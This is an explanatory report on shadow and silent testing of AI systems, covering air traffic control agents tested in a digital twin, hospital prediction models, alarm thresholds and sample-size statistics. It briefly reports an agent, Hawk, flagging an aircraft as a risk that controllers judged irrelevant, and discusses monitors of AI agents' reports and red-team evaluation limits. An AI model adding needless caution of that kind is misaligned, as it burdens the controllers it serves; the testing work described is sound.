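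Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, explain how the twin mixes real and simulated traffic. Testers choose one or more sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers divide among themselves. Outside those sectors, aircraft follow their recorded or live tracks. When an aircraft comes under a chosen sector's control, the twin starts simulating it, and from then on the aircraft follows the AI's instructions. In the example, A would climb to 36,000 feet and meet B, and the testers could watch what the AI did next.

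Aircraft outside the chosen sectors can't react to what the AI does. If it sends A into the next sector three minutes earlier than in reality, the aircraft there will still follow their recorded tracks, even if A is in the way. Human controllers can run the neighbouring sectors inside the twin, which solves the problem but takes up their time. Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe an early trial in which the project did this with past traffic. An AI controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above it.

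The twin also has to reproduce what a controller can't know, such as an aircraft's weight, how quickly its pilot will respond and the exact strength of the wind. The AI receives a wind forecast, while the twin moves the aircraft using a "true" wind that the AI can't see. A simulated pilot can respond late or misunderstand an instruction. To vary climbs and descents, the twin starts from BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance, and adds variations learned from past flights. Testers can therefore simulate one suggestion many times and see whether it stays safe when the pilot is slow or the aircraft climbs poorly.

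### How accurate is the twin?

Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the twin to evidence. In the first three of its four stages, they compare the stored data with the real world, the twin's replay with the stored data, and the twin's predictions with the replay. In the fourth, they examine whether the twin gives AI agents accurate information and carries out their instructions correctly. Separating the stages helps to locate faults. For example, if an aircraft is already in the wrong place in the replay, the fault lies in the data or in how the twin represents them, rather than in its predictions.

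Pepper and colleagues tested the predictions on one week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error was 566 feet per minute in descent rate and 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 1,009 feet per minute and 23 knots for BADA. The twin was clearly more accurate, but an error of 566 feet per minute, if it persists, would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude after two minutes, which exceeds the vertical minimum. Descents are the hardest phase to predict, and the error would matter much less for two aircraft in level flight.

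The team also compared simulated descents with real ones to check whether the twin's random variations match reality. The simulated times to reach the bottom would have to shift by an average of about 32 seconds to match the real times. In 32 seconds, A and B would close by more than 8 nautical miles. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for such differences, and they say they do not yet claim the twin is accurate enough for its intended use. The twin also can't yet reproduce some instructions, including holding patterns.

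Live data will need further checks. Keane and colleagues propose one warning for data that are too old and another for types of traffic the twin wasn't built for. They would also compare the live stream with the historical record of the same period. Tests on past traffic can use wind data that meteorologists have since corrected, but a live test has only the forecast.

### Hawk, Falcon and Mallard

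Bluebird's researchers have built several AI controllers, which they call agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the two that have taken a trainee controller's exam. One of them, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their routes and get them to their cruising altitudes. Hawk chooses only the next instruction and doesn't plan beyond it.

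Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points and altitudes. An optimisation program repeatedly adjusts these paths to find a set that is safe, gets every aircraft to its agreed exit and wastes as little time and fuel as possible. If changing one aircraft's path affects others, Falcon plans them all together.

Mallard, a newer agent, also follows rules, but it tests each manoeuvre in the digital twin before choosing it. It is meant for airspace where aircraft keep to fixed, satellite-guided lanes. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain that it simulates up to an hour ahead, with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. When it finds several conflicts, it solves the earliest and then simulates all the traffic again. Otherwise, it might solve a later conflict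 that the first change already removed, or miss a new one that the change created. If a solution leads to further conflicts that it can't resolve within three steps, it goes back and tries another. If nothing works, it sends the two aircraft to free altitudes and alerts a human controller, which the researchers count as a failure.

Testers need Mallard's method to judge hidden advice, but using the same twin to choose advice and to test it creates a problem. If the twin makes aircraft climb too quickly, Mallard may choose a climb that is unsafe in reality, and a test in that twin will show the climb as safe. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the twin would affect the agent's decisions. A test on a separate simulator, or against real tracks, would be more likely to reveal those errors. So far, Mallard has had only early tests on a few simple training exercises.

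### Taking the trainee controllers' exam

Even an accurate twin isn't enough to establish whether an agent controls traffic well, so the Bluebird team asked the instructors who assess human trainees to judge the agents. New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the exercises in the twin and kept the exam exercises hidden from the agents, as the college does with its students.

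These exercises have to match the college's simulator rather than real flights. To check this, the team gave the twin the instructions that trainees had given at the college and compared the aircraft's positions with those in the simulator. In the three exam exercises, the average error was at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, each half the separation minimum. In one exercise, 7.9% of the aircraft exceeded a limit, and the team checked by hand that this hadn't created or removed a conflict. The limits are fairly loose, since two aircraft that were each off by 500 feet in opposite directions would be 1,000 feet closer together or further apart than intended.

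Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute simulated exercises. An instructor watched each exercise, wrote a detailed report, and graded the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling technique, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then read all the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The exam left out radio communication and the human qualities that the college also assesses, such as resilience after a mistake.

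In a separate test of whether instructors agree on the grades, at least seven instructors independently scored 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some with a human trainee in control and some with an agent. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This is well above what the team got by shuffling the scores at random, but two instructors could still easily disagree about a particular run. The scores were about as consistent for agents as for trainees, so the agents' unfamiliar style doesn't seem to have made grading harder. The study didn't test whether different assessors would reach the same final verdict from the reports.

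Neither agent passed:

| Agent and exam date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments recorded no loss of separation by either. Controllers learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, for instance because the radio fails. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six occasions when it hadn't ensured separation in this way. Falcon had the same weakness in several situations. Both agents would have received full marks on a test that counted only breaches of the 5-mile or 1,000-foot minimum.

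This stricter standard also helps testers judge hidden advice, because they can apply it to one instruction at a time. They only need to predict what would happen if everyone then stayed silent, so they don't have to guess what the AI would have suggested next. The twin includes an automatic version of the check, with wide margins for uncertainty.

Instructors can also recognise excessive caution. In the later exercises that Procter and colleagues describe, Hawk marked one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots. At that rate, a gap of 10 nautical miles would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5, so they thought the aircraft was never relevant.

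One agent failed partly because it had to work in real time. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team limited how far ahead the agent could plan so it could keep up during the exam. It then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon, who did not name the agent, thinks it lacked processing power and that its design was not at fault. He may be right, but only a new exam with faster software could confirm it. A simulator can pause while an agent computes its plan. A test that allowed this would have shown how good the plans could be, but not that they came too late to use.

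All the traffic in the exam was simulated, though Cannon calls it a "live trial". The results show how the agents compare with trainees on a basic course, but provide little evidence of how the agents would cope with real traffic over London.

### Has the live shadow trial happened?

Bluebird planned to go further in 2026 with a shadow-mode trial. Karp and Iannotta report that live flight data would leave NATS's operations room through a one-way connection, so none of the AI's output could get back in. The AI would give instructions to digital aircraft in the twin, and the researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers directing the real aircraft.

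Because the digital aircraft would follow the AI, the two versions of the traffic would soon differ, and comparing individual instructions would become less and less meaningful. The researchers could still compare totals, such as delays, fuel use and the number of instructions. They could also count how often aircraft lost separation in the twin, though errors in the twin or neighbouring aircraft that couldn't react might cause some of those losses.

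There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the trial had taken place. Early in the year, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had obtained a live data stream but was still developing the twin's ability to use it, and they described the trial as an aim. In March, NATS reported two awards for the project in a statement that didn't mention a trial. In November, Procter and colleagues described only simulated exercises, and Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, wrote that the details of how such agents may be deployed "remain unspecified".

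*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* uses an imagined case to discuss how to explain an agent's decisions. In that case, the agent has passed the simulator exam and now advises a controller on live traffic. The paper states that the real agent is still in simulation-based research, though the imagined case could give the impression that the project is further along.

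## How are the causes of errors found, and what is changed?

Once testers have marked the false alarms, missed events and unsafe suggestions in the log, they look for the causes. They group similar errors, propose a cause for the largest or most dangerous group, and test the idea by changing one thing and rerunning the system on the logged inputs. If the errors disappear, they keep the change and rerun older cases to check that it hasn't broken anything. Then they put the repaired system back into shadow mode, on live data it has never processed, and repeat the process.

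### Sorting the errors

Some errors in a log are not caused by the system. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* used stored patient records to test whether a language model could tell when a cancer had come back. Reviewers examined all 134 false positives among 29,788 predictions and confirmed only 38 as model errors. They sent the other 96 to a thoracic radiologist, who checked the patients' scans. In 32 of these, the model had reasoned correctly and the mismatch came from limits of the study. Testers who skip this step may waste time repairing a system when the reference standard was wrong.

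It helps to group the real errors by the repair they need. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) does this for a system that looks for security flaws by comparing software with its written specification. Of the 16 false positives analysed in depth, 8 occurred because the system misjudged which parts of the software could trust each other, 6 because it misread the code, and 2 because it misunderstood the specification. The proposed repairs are to state the trust boundaries explicitly, to give the system more context or a second pass when it reads code, and to make it reread the specification before reporting a flaw. The system already had a general filter at the end, which caught half of the errors about trust but neither of the misunderstandings of the specification, so a filter of this kind would not replace these repairs.

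Six causes cover most of the errors in shadow tests:

| Cause | How to test for it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Put corrected values into the same cases | Repair the data feed, or drop the input |
| Dataset drift | Run the unchanged system on equally complete data from both periods | Rescale the values or retrain on newer data |
| Badly set threshold | Keep the scores and vary only the threshold | Set it again from local data |
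| Defective rule | Switch the rule off or edit it, then rerun | Rewrite the rule |
| Missing context | Add the missing fact to the same cases | Make it an input |
| Use outside the intended scope | Score the doubtful group separately | Exclude the group, or retrain and test for it |

Dataset drift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. This definition covers both a changed file format and a change in the patients, but the two need very different repairs.

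### The Toronto kidney model

The distinction mattered for the kidney ultrasound model that failed on its first live patients. A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) built it for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Most cases resolve on their own, but some children have an obstruction and need surgery. To find out which children do, doctors repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years and sometimes order painful tests that involve radiation. The model estimates the chance of obstruction from two ultrasound images.

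On stored data, its AUC was 0.90. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged all 387 unobstructed kidneys along with the 136 obstructed ones. (There were only 150 patients, because Kwong and colleagues counted each ultrasound of a kidney separately.)

The uncertainty range around the AUC also ran from 0.50 to 0.50, as one would expect if the model gave practically every image the same score. A change in the patients could easily make a model less accurate but would be unlikely to make all its scores alike, so in hindsight the range was a sign of faulty input.

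The team considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. Of the obstructed kidneys, 42% were right kidneys, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment.

The team tested the first two by giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs. The AUC rose only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero raised it to 0.57, and setting every side to zero raised it to 0.54. Neither version cleared more than about 0.5% of the unobstructed kidneys.

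The team then examined the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. Processing the new images the same way as the originals didn't solve the problem. But when the team also saved the results as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

The paper does not explain why the format mattered so much. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and some software loads the two formats on different numerical scales, so either could be responsible. Repairing the images also allowed a fairer test of age and side, because a fault in every image can hide other effects. After the repair, the model reached 0.85 with age and side and 0.84 without them, so they made very little difference.

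In the second silent trial, after retraining, the AUC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without. For the version with age and side, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 54%, up from zero. Even so, a smaller share of the alarms was correct:

| | First silent trial, original model | Second silent trial, repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed kidneys | 136 | 75 |
| Unobstructed kidneys | 387 | 636 |
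| Correct alarms | 136 | about 73 |
| False alarms | 387 | about 293 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 26% | about 20% |

The share of correct alarms fell because obstruction was rarer in the second group, at 10.5% of kidneys instead of 26%. If a model had flagged every kidney in the second trial, 10.5% of its alarms would have been correct, and the repaired model nearly doubled that share. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 43% of its alarms would have been correct on the first trial's mix of kidneys. A team judging the repair only by the share of correct alarms might have thought the repair had made the model worse.

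The specificity of 54% may slightly overstate the benefit of the repair. Among the unobstructed kidneys, 17% had the most severe swelling (more than 14 millimetres across) in the first trial, compared with 11% in the second. The second trial therefore probably had a smaller share of kidneys that were easy to mistake for obstructed ones.

The team also checked whether the repaired model worked equally well for different groups of children. Sensitivity was above 90% for both sexes, for swelling on each side and for each make of ultrasound machine, but the figure for girls is based on only six obstructed kidneys. The paper says specificity was above 50% in every group, but its table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left, where most of the obstructions were.

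### Have the patients changed, or only the data feed?

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent run on 884 live clinical notes from May to July 2025. The system performed worse than it had on stored notes, which the paper attributes to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. That is plausible, but a faulty data feed could produce the same drop.

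*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate the two. The team's model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium. From July 2020 to June 2021, it ran live with its predictions hidden, covering 26,864 hospital stays. The team had developed the model on data from a research database, which receives information between a day and a week late, after much tidying. The live model used a new feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

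After the silent run, the team extracted the data for the same patients and period again, this time from the research database. That gave three AUCs: 0.778 on stored data from the previous year, 0.783 on stored data from the year of the test, and 0.767 on the live data. The difference between the two stored results reflects the passage of time, and the difference between the last two reflects the data feed:

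total drop = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

By this measure, the model would have done slightly better in the second year if the live data had been as good as the stored data. But the drop was small, and its uncertainty range included zero.

By contrast, nearly all the loss of accuracy in the predicted probabilities came with time, not with the switch to live data. The team measured this accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, for which lower is better. The score was 0.163 for the earlier year, 0.186 on the stored data for the test year and 0.189 on the live data. A better data feed would help the model rank patients, but correcting the probabilities would require recalibrating the model on newer data.

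Ötles and colleagues looked for the faulty part of the feed by replacing one group of live inputs at a time with the stored versions. They used the first half of the run, when the live AUC was 0.769. Swapping in the stored medication histories raised the AUC to 0.787, and swapping in the stored current medications raised it to 0.774. No other group raised it by more than 0.003. The live medication histories came from the research database, with newer tables added to cover the most recent days, and the two sources evidently didn't fit together well.

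Looking for large differences in the scores was much more useful than counting mismatched inputs would have been. Large score differences occurred in only 46 hospital stays, and 41 of those included many days on which the live feed had failed to run. In contrast, 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the two sources at least once, and most of those differences hardly mattered.

Supplying correct data can make a system worse if its training data lacked them. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that warns of deterioration in cardiac intensive care. Two of its inputs are the number of active medications and whether the patient is on a drip. The training data contained no prescription records, so both inputs were always zero and the model never learned how other values relate to deterioration. A live hospital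 feed would supply the real values, with unpredictable effects. Boulanger's repair keeps both inputs at zero until someone retrains the model on data that include prescriptions.

### A threshold that almost nothing reached

The same bedside system had a fixed alarm threshold of 0.72. Its scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.72 means the patient has about a 72% chance of deteriorating within 12 hours. The system scores each patient every five minutes. Deterioration followed within 12 hours of only 4.4% of these scores, and very few patients ever reach 0.72.

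Boulanger found the problem on stored records rather than in a live test. Only 621 of 160,748 windows reached the alarm threshold. The system raised an alarm in 4.3% of the windows before a deterioration, and in 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. A tester who looked only at false alarms would have been satisfied, because the specificity would have been above 99% even if all 621 alarms had been false.

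The model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.816, but its alarm threshold was at fault. Nobody had derived the threshold from data, although the software's settings described it as the best value. Boulanger replaced it with 0.153, the value with the best F1 score, which balances the share of events caught against the share of alarms that are correct. In a larger set of stored windows, the new threshold caught 35.2% of those that preceded a deterioration, and 27.9% of its alarms were correct. Catching 90% would require a threshold of 0.023 and produce about 12 alarms for every correct one, before any grouping of repeated alarms.

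Boulanger concludes that every hospital should set the alarm threshold from its own outcomes. A hospital that copies another's threshold may get a system that almost never raises an alarm, and staff are unlikely to complain about that. Testers can catch this early by estimating how many alarms to expect each day and investigating if there are far fewer.

### A rule that misfired on star ratings

Wu tested a monitor that reads the reports a group of AI agents sends to a user. It looks for internal errors that have turned into fluent but false text. One rule flags filler that appears three or more times, because a failed job had once produced reports made of such filler.

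On its first run in shadow mode, the rule flagged star ratings, which about ten of the agents' sources legitimately repeat, so it would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu changed the rule the same day to check how much descriptive text a repeated passage contains, so that it ignores ratings but still catches repeated sentences. Wu also added a permanent test for the star ratings and reran ten old cases. The monitor flagged all six known failures and none of the four sound reports. It then ran for 26 days without an alarm, which proves little unless there were failures to detect in that time.

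Rerunning old cases is useful only if the rules are what detect the failures. Wu therefore switched off one rule at a time and checked that the failure it guards against then went undetected. Wu took this precaution because the same software had once spent months running 67 checks that tested nothing. Rerunning old cases still has a limit, since the rules missed all four test failures for which Wu had not designed a rule.

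A later repair to the agents themselves passed all 22 new tests but did not fix the problem. A nightly summary was taking nearly all its material from a single month because the software read only one end of a growing archive. The first repair made it read the other end, so the summary drew on a different single month. The tests missed this because they checked that the mechanism worked, not which months the summary covered. A second repair chose material by its content, and Wu added a daily check on the mix of months in the finished summary.

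Rules that check a system's output can also contain errors. Boulanger's system has a language model write a short explanation of each alarm, and a filter rejects the text if too many of its numbers don't match the data supplied. In a worked example, the first version of the filter would have rejected two texts whose numbers were all correct. It didn't count the alarm threshold as a permitted number, and it treated the digits in an anonymous patient code as clinical measurements. Testers who looked only at the rejection rate could have concluded that the language model was inventing numbers.

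### Missing context and the danger of suppressing alarms

A system can raise a false alarm because it lacks a fact that any colleague would know. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores how suspicious each use of a company's cloud account is. About 38% of its false positives came from employees on authorised trips abroad, 31% from automated software deployment, and 21% from administrators doing maintenance at night. With the fixes, employees can register their trips, the system scores automated jobs by different standards, and administrators get extra trust during declared maintenance.

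These changes cut the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. The three causes accounted for about 6 percentage points of the original rate, so the changes removed fewer than half of the false positives they targeted. They also created a security risk, because someone who steals a traveller's password during a registered trip will now look less suspicious.

Any rule that suppresses alarms can hide true ones, and the usual statistics may improve even when it does. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are true. A new rule suppresses 400 of them, including 20 true ones. The remaining 600 alarms include 80 true ones, so the predictive value rises from 10% to 13%, but the system has lost a fifth of its true alarms.

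*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) shows how such rules accumulate. It studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, a condition under which it raises no alert. One rule, for example, raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software delete and recreate such tasks, so a maintainer excluded every action by a machine account, which belongs to a computer instead of a person. That stopped the false alarms, but the rule would now also miss an intruder who deletes the tasks through a machine account.

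Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, where a mistake would matter most. A program without special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name by choosing a suitable file name. The study covers changes to rules, so it can't show how many real attacks the exclusions hid.

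Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say exclusions build up because someone is responsible for adding them when false alarms appear, but no one is responsible for removing them. In a shadow test, the system can keep logging the alarms it would have suppressed, and testers can check them against the reference standard along with the other alarms. An expiry date on each exclusion would force someone to review it.

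### Changing the display, the wording and the scope

Sometimes the best fix is to change how people see the alarms while leaving the model and its alarms alone. The Toronto ward reduced interruptions by capping CHARTwatch's phone alarms at five per patient. Pou-Prom and colleagues explain that the patient's high-risk status stayed visible in the doctors' handover tool and the nurses' emails.

Kwong and colleagues used their silent trials to design a display for the kidney model. It shows the probability of surgery, the two images as the model received them, and a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. Because users see the processed images, they may notice if one is badly cropped or damaged. Untrained users got a result in less than a minute on average.

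The team also surveyed 44 families after clinic visits. Thirty-four most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts. About two thirds of the families supported its use. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about AI. Making the model more accurate would not have addressed these concerns, so the team planned to explain to families that the model assists the clinician and doesn't replace the visit.

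Wording can mislead even when every number is right. Boulanger's software gave the language model a list headed "Top physiological drivers", which included measurements that lowered the patient's risk. In one constructed example, the list contained "systolic bp rate (reduced)". "Reduced" meant that the measurement had lowered the risk score, but a doctor would probably think that the patient's blood pressure was falling. The language model left this item out of its explanation, but the fixed backup template named it as a main reason for the alarm. Boulanger has since corrected the list, and recommends that the template name only measurements that raise the risk.

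Findings can also change which patients the system covers. When COVID-19 reached the Toronto ward, the hospital moved some patients to other units and created new medical teams. The CHARTwatch team had to make sure the system still found the right patients and alerted the right doctors. The team decided to include patients with COVID-19, although the training data had no cases of the disease, and checked the model's performance before launch.

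The kidney model's next study will include a narrower group of children than its silent trials did. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the study's registry entry, which listed it in May as not yet recruiting. Clinicians will see the model's prediction after making their own plan, and a separate expert will make the final decision. The study will include only children up to 24 months old whose scans were taken at SickKids, and will exclude those with certain other urinary abnormalities or earlier kidney surgery. No reasons for these limits appear in the entry, but the silent data would justify at least the age limit. Only three of the 75 obstructed kidneys in the second trial were in children older than two, far too few to show how often the model misses an obstruction at that age.

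### Why a repaired system needs new data

Each time testers use shadow data to choose between versions of a system, the data become weaker evidence about the version they choose. Suppose a log contains 100 real events, and a team tries 20 versions that would each catch 80% of events in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically appear to catch about 87%, purely by chance. Versions of one system usually share many errors, which tends to make this exaggeration smaller but does not eliminate it.

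This is called overfitting to the shadow data. It can happen without retraining if developers adjust a threshold, add an exclusion or reword an instruction to a language model until the logged errors disappear.

Kwong and colleagues tried five modified versions of the kidney model on data from the first silent trial, so the 0.91 from new patients is better evidence that the repair worked than the 0.85 from that trial's data.

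Khondker, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*, reused a silent-trial group of 202 patients to compare models that look at one ultrasound with models that combine several visits. None of the multi-visit models was significantly better. Reusing test data mainly creates false improvements, so it does little to weaken a finding of no significant improvement.

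*The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management* (Erdman, Rickard and colleagues, 2024) reports results that need more caution. Specificity was above 70% in a test set of 202 patients from SickKids, compared with 54% in the second silent trial, which also had 202 patients. If these are the same children, the team already knew how an earlier version had performed on them, and the results from three other hospitals are better evidence. At those hospitals, the AUC was at least 0.90, sensitivity at least 80% and specificity above 50%. The model's designers had aimed for 90% sensitivity, so a figure as low as 80% at one hospital suggests that this threshold doesn't transfer perfectly either.

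The people who study a model's errors can also change how they treat patients. A nurse practitioner who oversaw the kidney model learned to anticipate its answers and began sending fewer children for invasive scans, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. If a clinician who can anticipate the model's answers also treats patients in the next silent trial, those answers are no longer fully hidden.

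A repair can also introduce faults that appear only in live use. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of AI agents that control physical machines, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. Of the faults that the two stages found, 40% appeared only in shadow mode. These included every detected case in which an upgraded agent became unstable when it retried a failed action, because the instability depended on live timing.

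*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that teams consider revalidation after any change to the model, its instructions, its knowledge sources, its interface or its permissions. Not every change needs a full new trial. Correcting a label on the screen may need only a quick check with users, while a new threshold changes which patients set off alarms and needs fresh cases. A team that expects several rounds of repair can divide the live period in advance, use the earlier months to find and fix faults, and not look at outcomes from the later months until it has frozen the final version.

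## How long must a shadow test run?

A shadow test needs to run until it has covered enough relevant events and enough of the conditions in which people will use the system. The number of days is a poor guide to either. P-WIN's 90 days in one intensive care unit included 99 critical events, while the Epic sepsis model's six months in nine hospitals included about 5,800 cases of sepsis.

How long a shadow test must run depends on what testers want to measure. They need real events to measure sensitivity, the share of events the system catches. If a system catches about 80% of them, testers need roughly 60 events to measure that figure to within 10 percentage points, and roughly 250 to measure it to within 5. A unit with one event a day would supply 60 in two months, but a ward with one a week would need more than a year. Testers measure false alarms on cases without an event, which usually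 accumulate fast. How precisely they can measure the rate of unsafe suggestions depends on how many suggestions reviewers have read.

A test can collect plenty of events and still miss important conditions. The Toronto hospital planned to end CHARTwatch's silent period around March 2020. If it had, it would have known little about how the system performed on a ward full of COVID-19 patients.

Sometimes a test includes every condition but not in the proportions found in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests reweighting the results to match those proportions. For example, a system might make errors in 1% of 900 daytime cases and 5% of 100 night-time cases, an overall rate of 1.4%. If 40% of cases in real use come at night, the expected rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. Reweighting can't help with a condition that never came up in the test, because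 there are no results to weight.

### The rule of three

If reviewers read *n* independent suggestions and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe suggestions is probably low, but it needn't be zero. Call the true rate *p*. Each suggestion then has a probability of 1 − *p* of being safe, and the chance that all *n* are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

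(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time.

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 2,995. Ruling out 1 in 100 takes only 299. Stopping early risks missing a harm. One that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 22% chance of not appearing in 1,500 cases (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22) and a 59% chance of not appearing in 520.

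Some harms are too rare for any practical test. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 suggestions takes about 300,000 suggestions without that harm, and a ward that produces 50 a day would need more than 16 years to supply them.

If one unsafe suggestion appears, the upper limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 cases with no second unsafe suggestion. But a team that planned for 3,000 cases can't just extend the test to 4,700 after finding one. The second chance to pass raises the risk of wrongly passing a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 from 5% to nearly 8%. Testers should fix the number of cases in advance or use a statistical method that allows for repeated looks at the data.

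### Twenty-six days without an alarm

Wu's monitor of AI agents ran in shadow mode for 26 days without an alarm. The false alarm about star ratings came before those 26 days. By the rule of three, the monitor probably raises false alarms on fewer than 3/26 of days, or about one day in nine. This is fairly weak reassurance, because a monitor that averaged one false alarm every two weeks would still go 26 days without one about 15% of the time.

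If nothing went wrong in those 26 days, they are no evidence that the monitor can detect failures, because a monitor that was switched off would have left the same record. The monitor also raised no alarms in the first 12 days after its alarms began to count. The share of correct alarms for those 12 days is therefore zero divided by zero, which Wu reports as undefined instead of 100%.

At least one fault was probably present during the 26 days, in a part of the software that the monitor doesn't read. On 28 September, the operator found that two jobs had been saving nearly empty notes for about five months. The software had recorded all 327 notes as successes. Of 24 earlier incidents that Wu classified, 16 had left no trace in the text that the monitor reads. Testers should therefore count the events that the system could have detected separately from those it couldn't.

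### Planted faults and simulated events

When real events are scarce, testers can put known errors into the system's copy of the data and check whether the system raises an alarm. Nobody will treat a patient or redirect an aircraft because of a planted error, since the copy is separate and the alarms stay hidden. Testers can simulate events that are too dangerous to stage, such as two aircraft on a collision course.

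Kaur recommends a similar check for tests meant to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. The testers first try their method on a model they know can give such answers. If they don't know how often the method succeeds there, they can't tell how much its failure on a new model means.

Testers should report planted and simulated events separately from live ones. Suppose a system catches 3 of the 5 real events in a live test and all 95 faults that the testers planted. Its pooled sensitivity is 98%, but its sensitivity to real events is only 60%. The 98% mostly reflects how many faults the testers planted and how easy they were to spot. Planted faults also make events look more common than they are, which inflates the positive predictive value.

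People plant the faults they can think of, and a system may do much worse on the ones they don't. Wu's monitor, for example, missed all four test failures for which it had no rule. But four is a small sample, and a monitor that catches half of all new failures would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Making more faults from the same template doesn't help much, because a system that catches one will probably catch them all.

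### Why 3,000 cases can count as far fewer

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from one unchanged system, and that reviewers recognise every harm. The table shows how 3,000 clean cases shrink when one of these assumptions fails, or when testers want to know about a particular season or group:

| Problem | Example | Clean cases that count | Rate the test can rule out |
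|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 independent cases | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Repeated cases | 10 suggestions for each of 300 patients, with a correlation of 0.1 | About 1,580 | 1 in 530 |
| Seasons | A quarter of the cases came in winter | 750 for winter | 1 in 250 |
| Rare groups | 2% of the cases concern pregnant patients | 60 for pregnant patients | 1 in 20 |
| Software updates | A major update came after 2,000 cases | 1,000 for the new version | 1 in 330 |
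| Missed harms | Reviewers recognise 80% of unsafe suggestions | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |

Repeated cases count for less because errors tend to cluster. If a system misreads a patient's kidney function, all ten of its dose suggestions for that patient may be wrong. Ten safe suggestions for one patient are likewise weaker evidence than ten for different patients. The usual correction is:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

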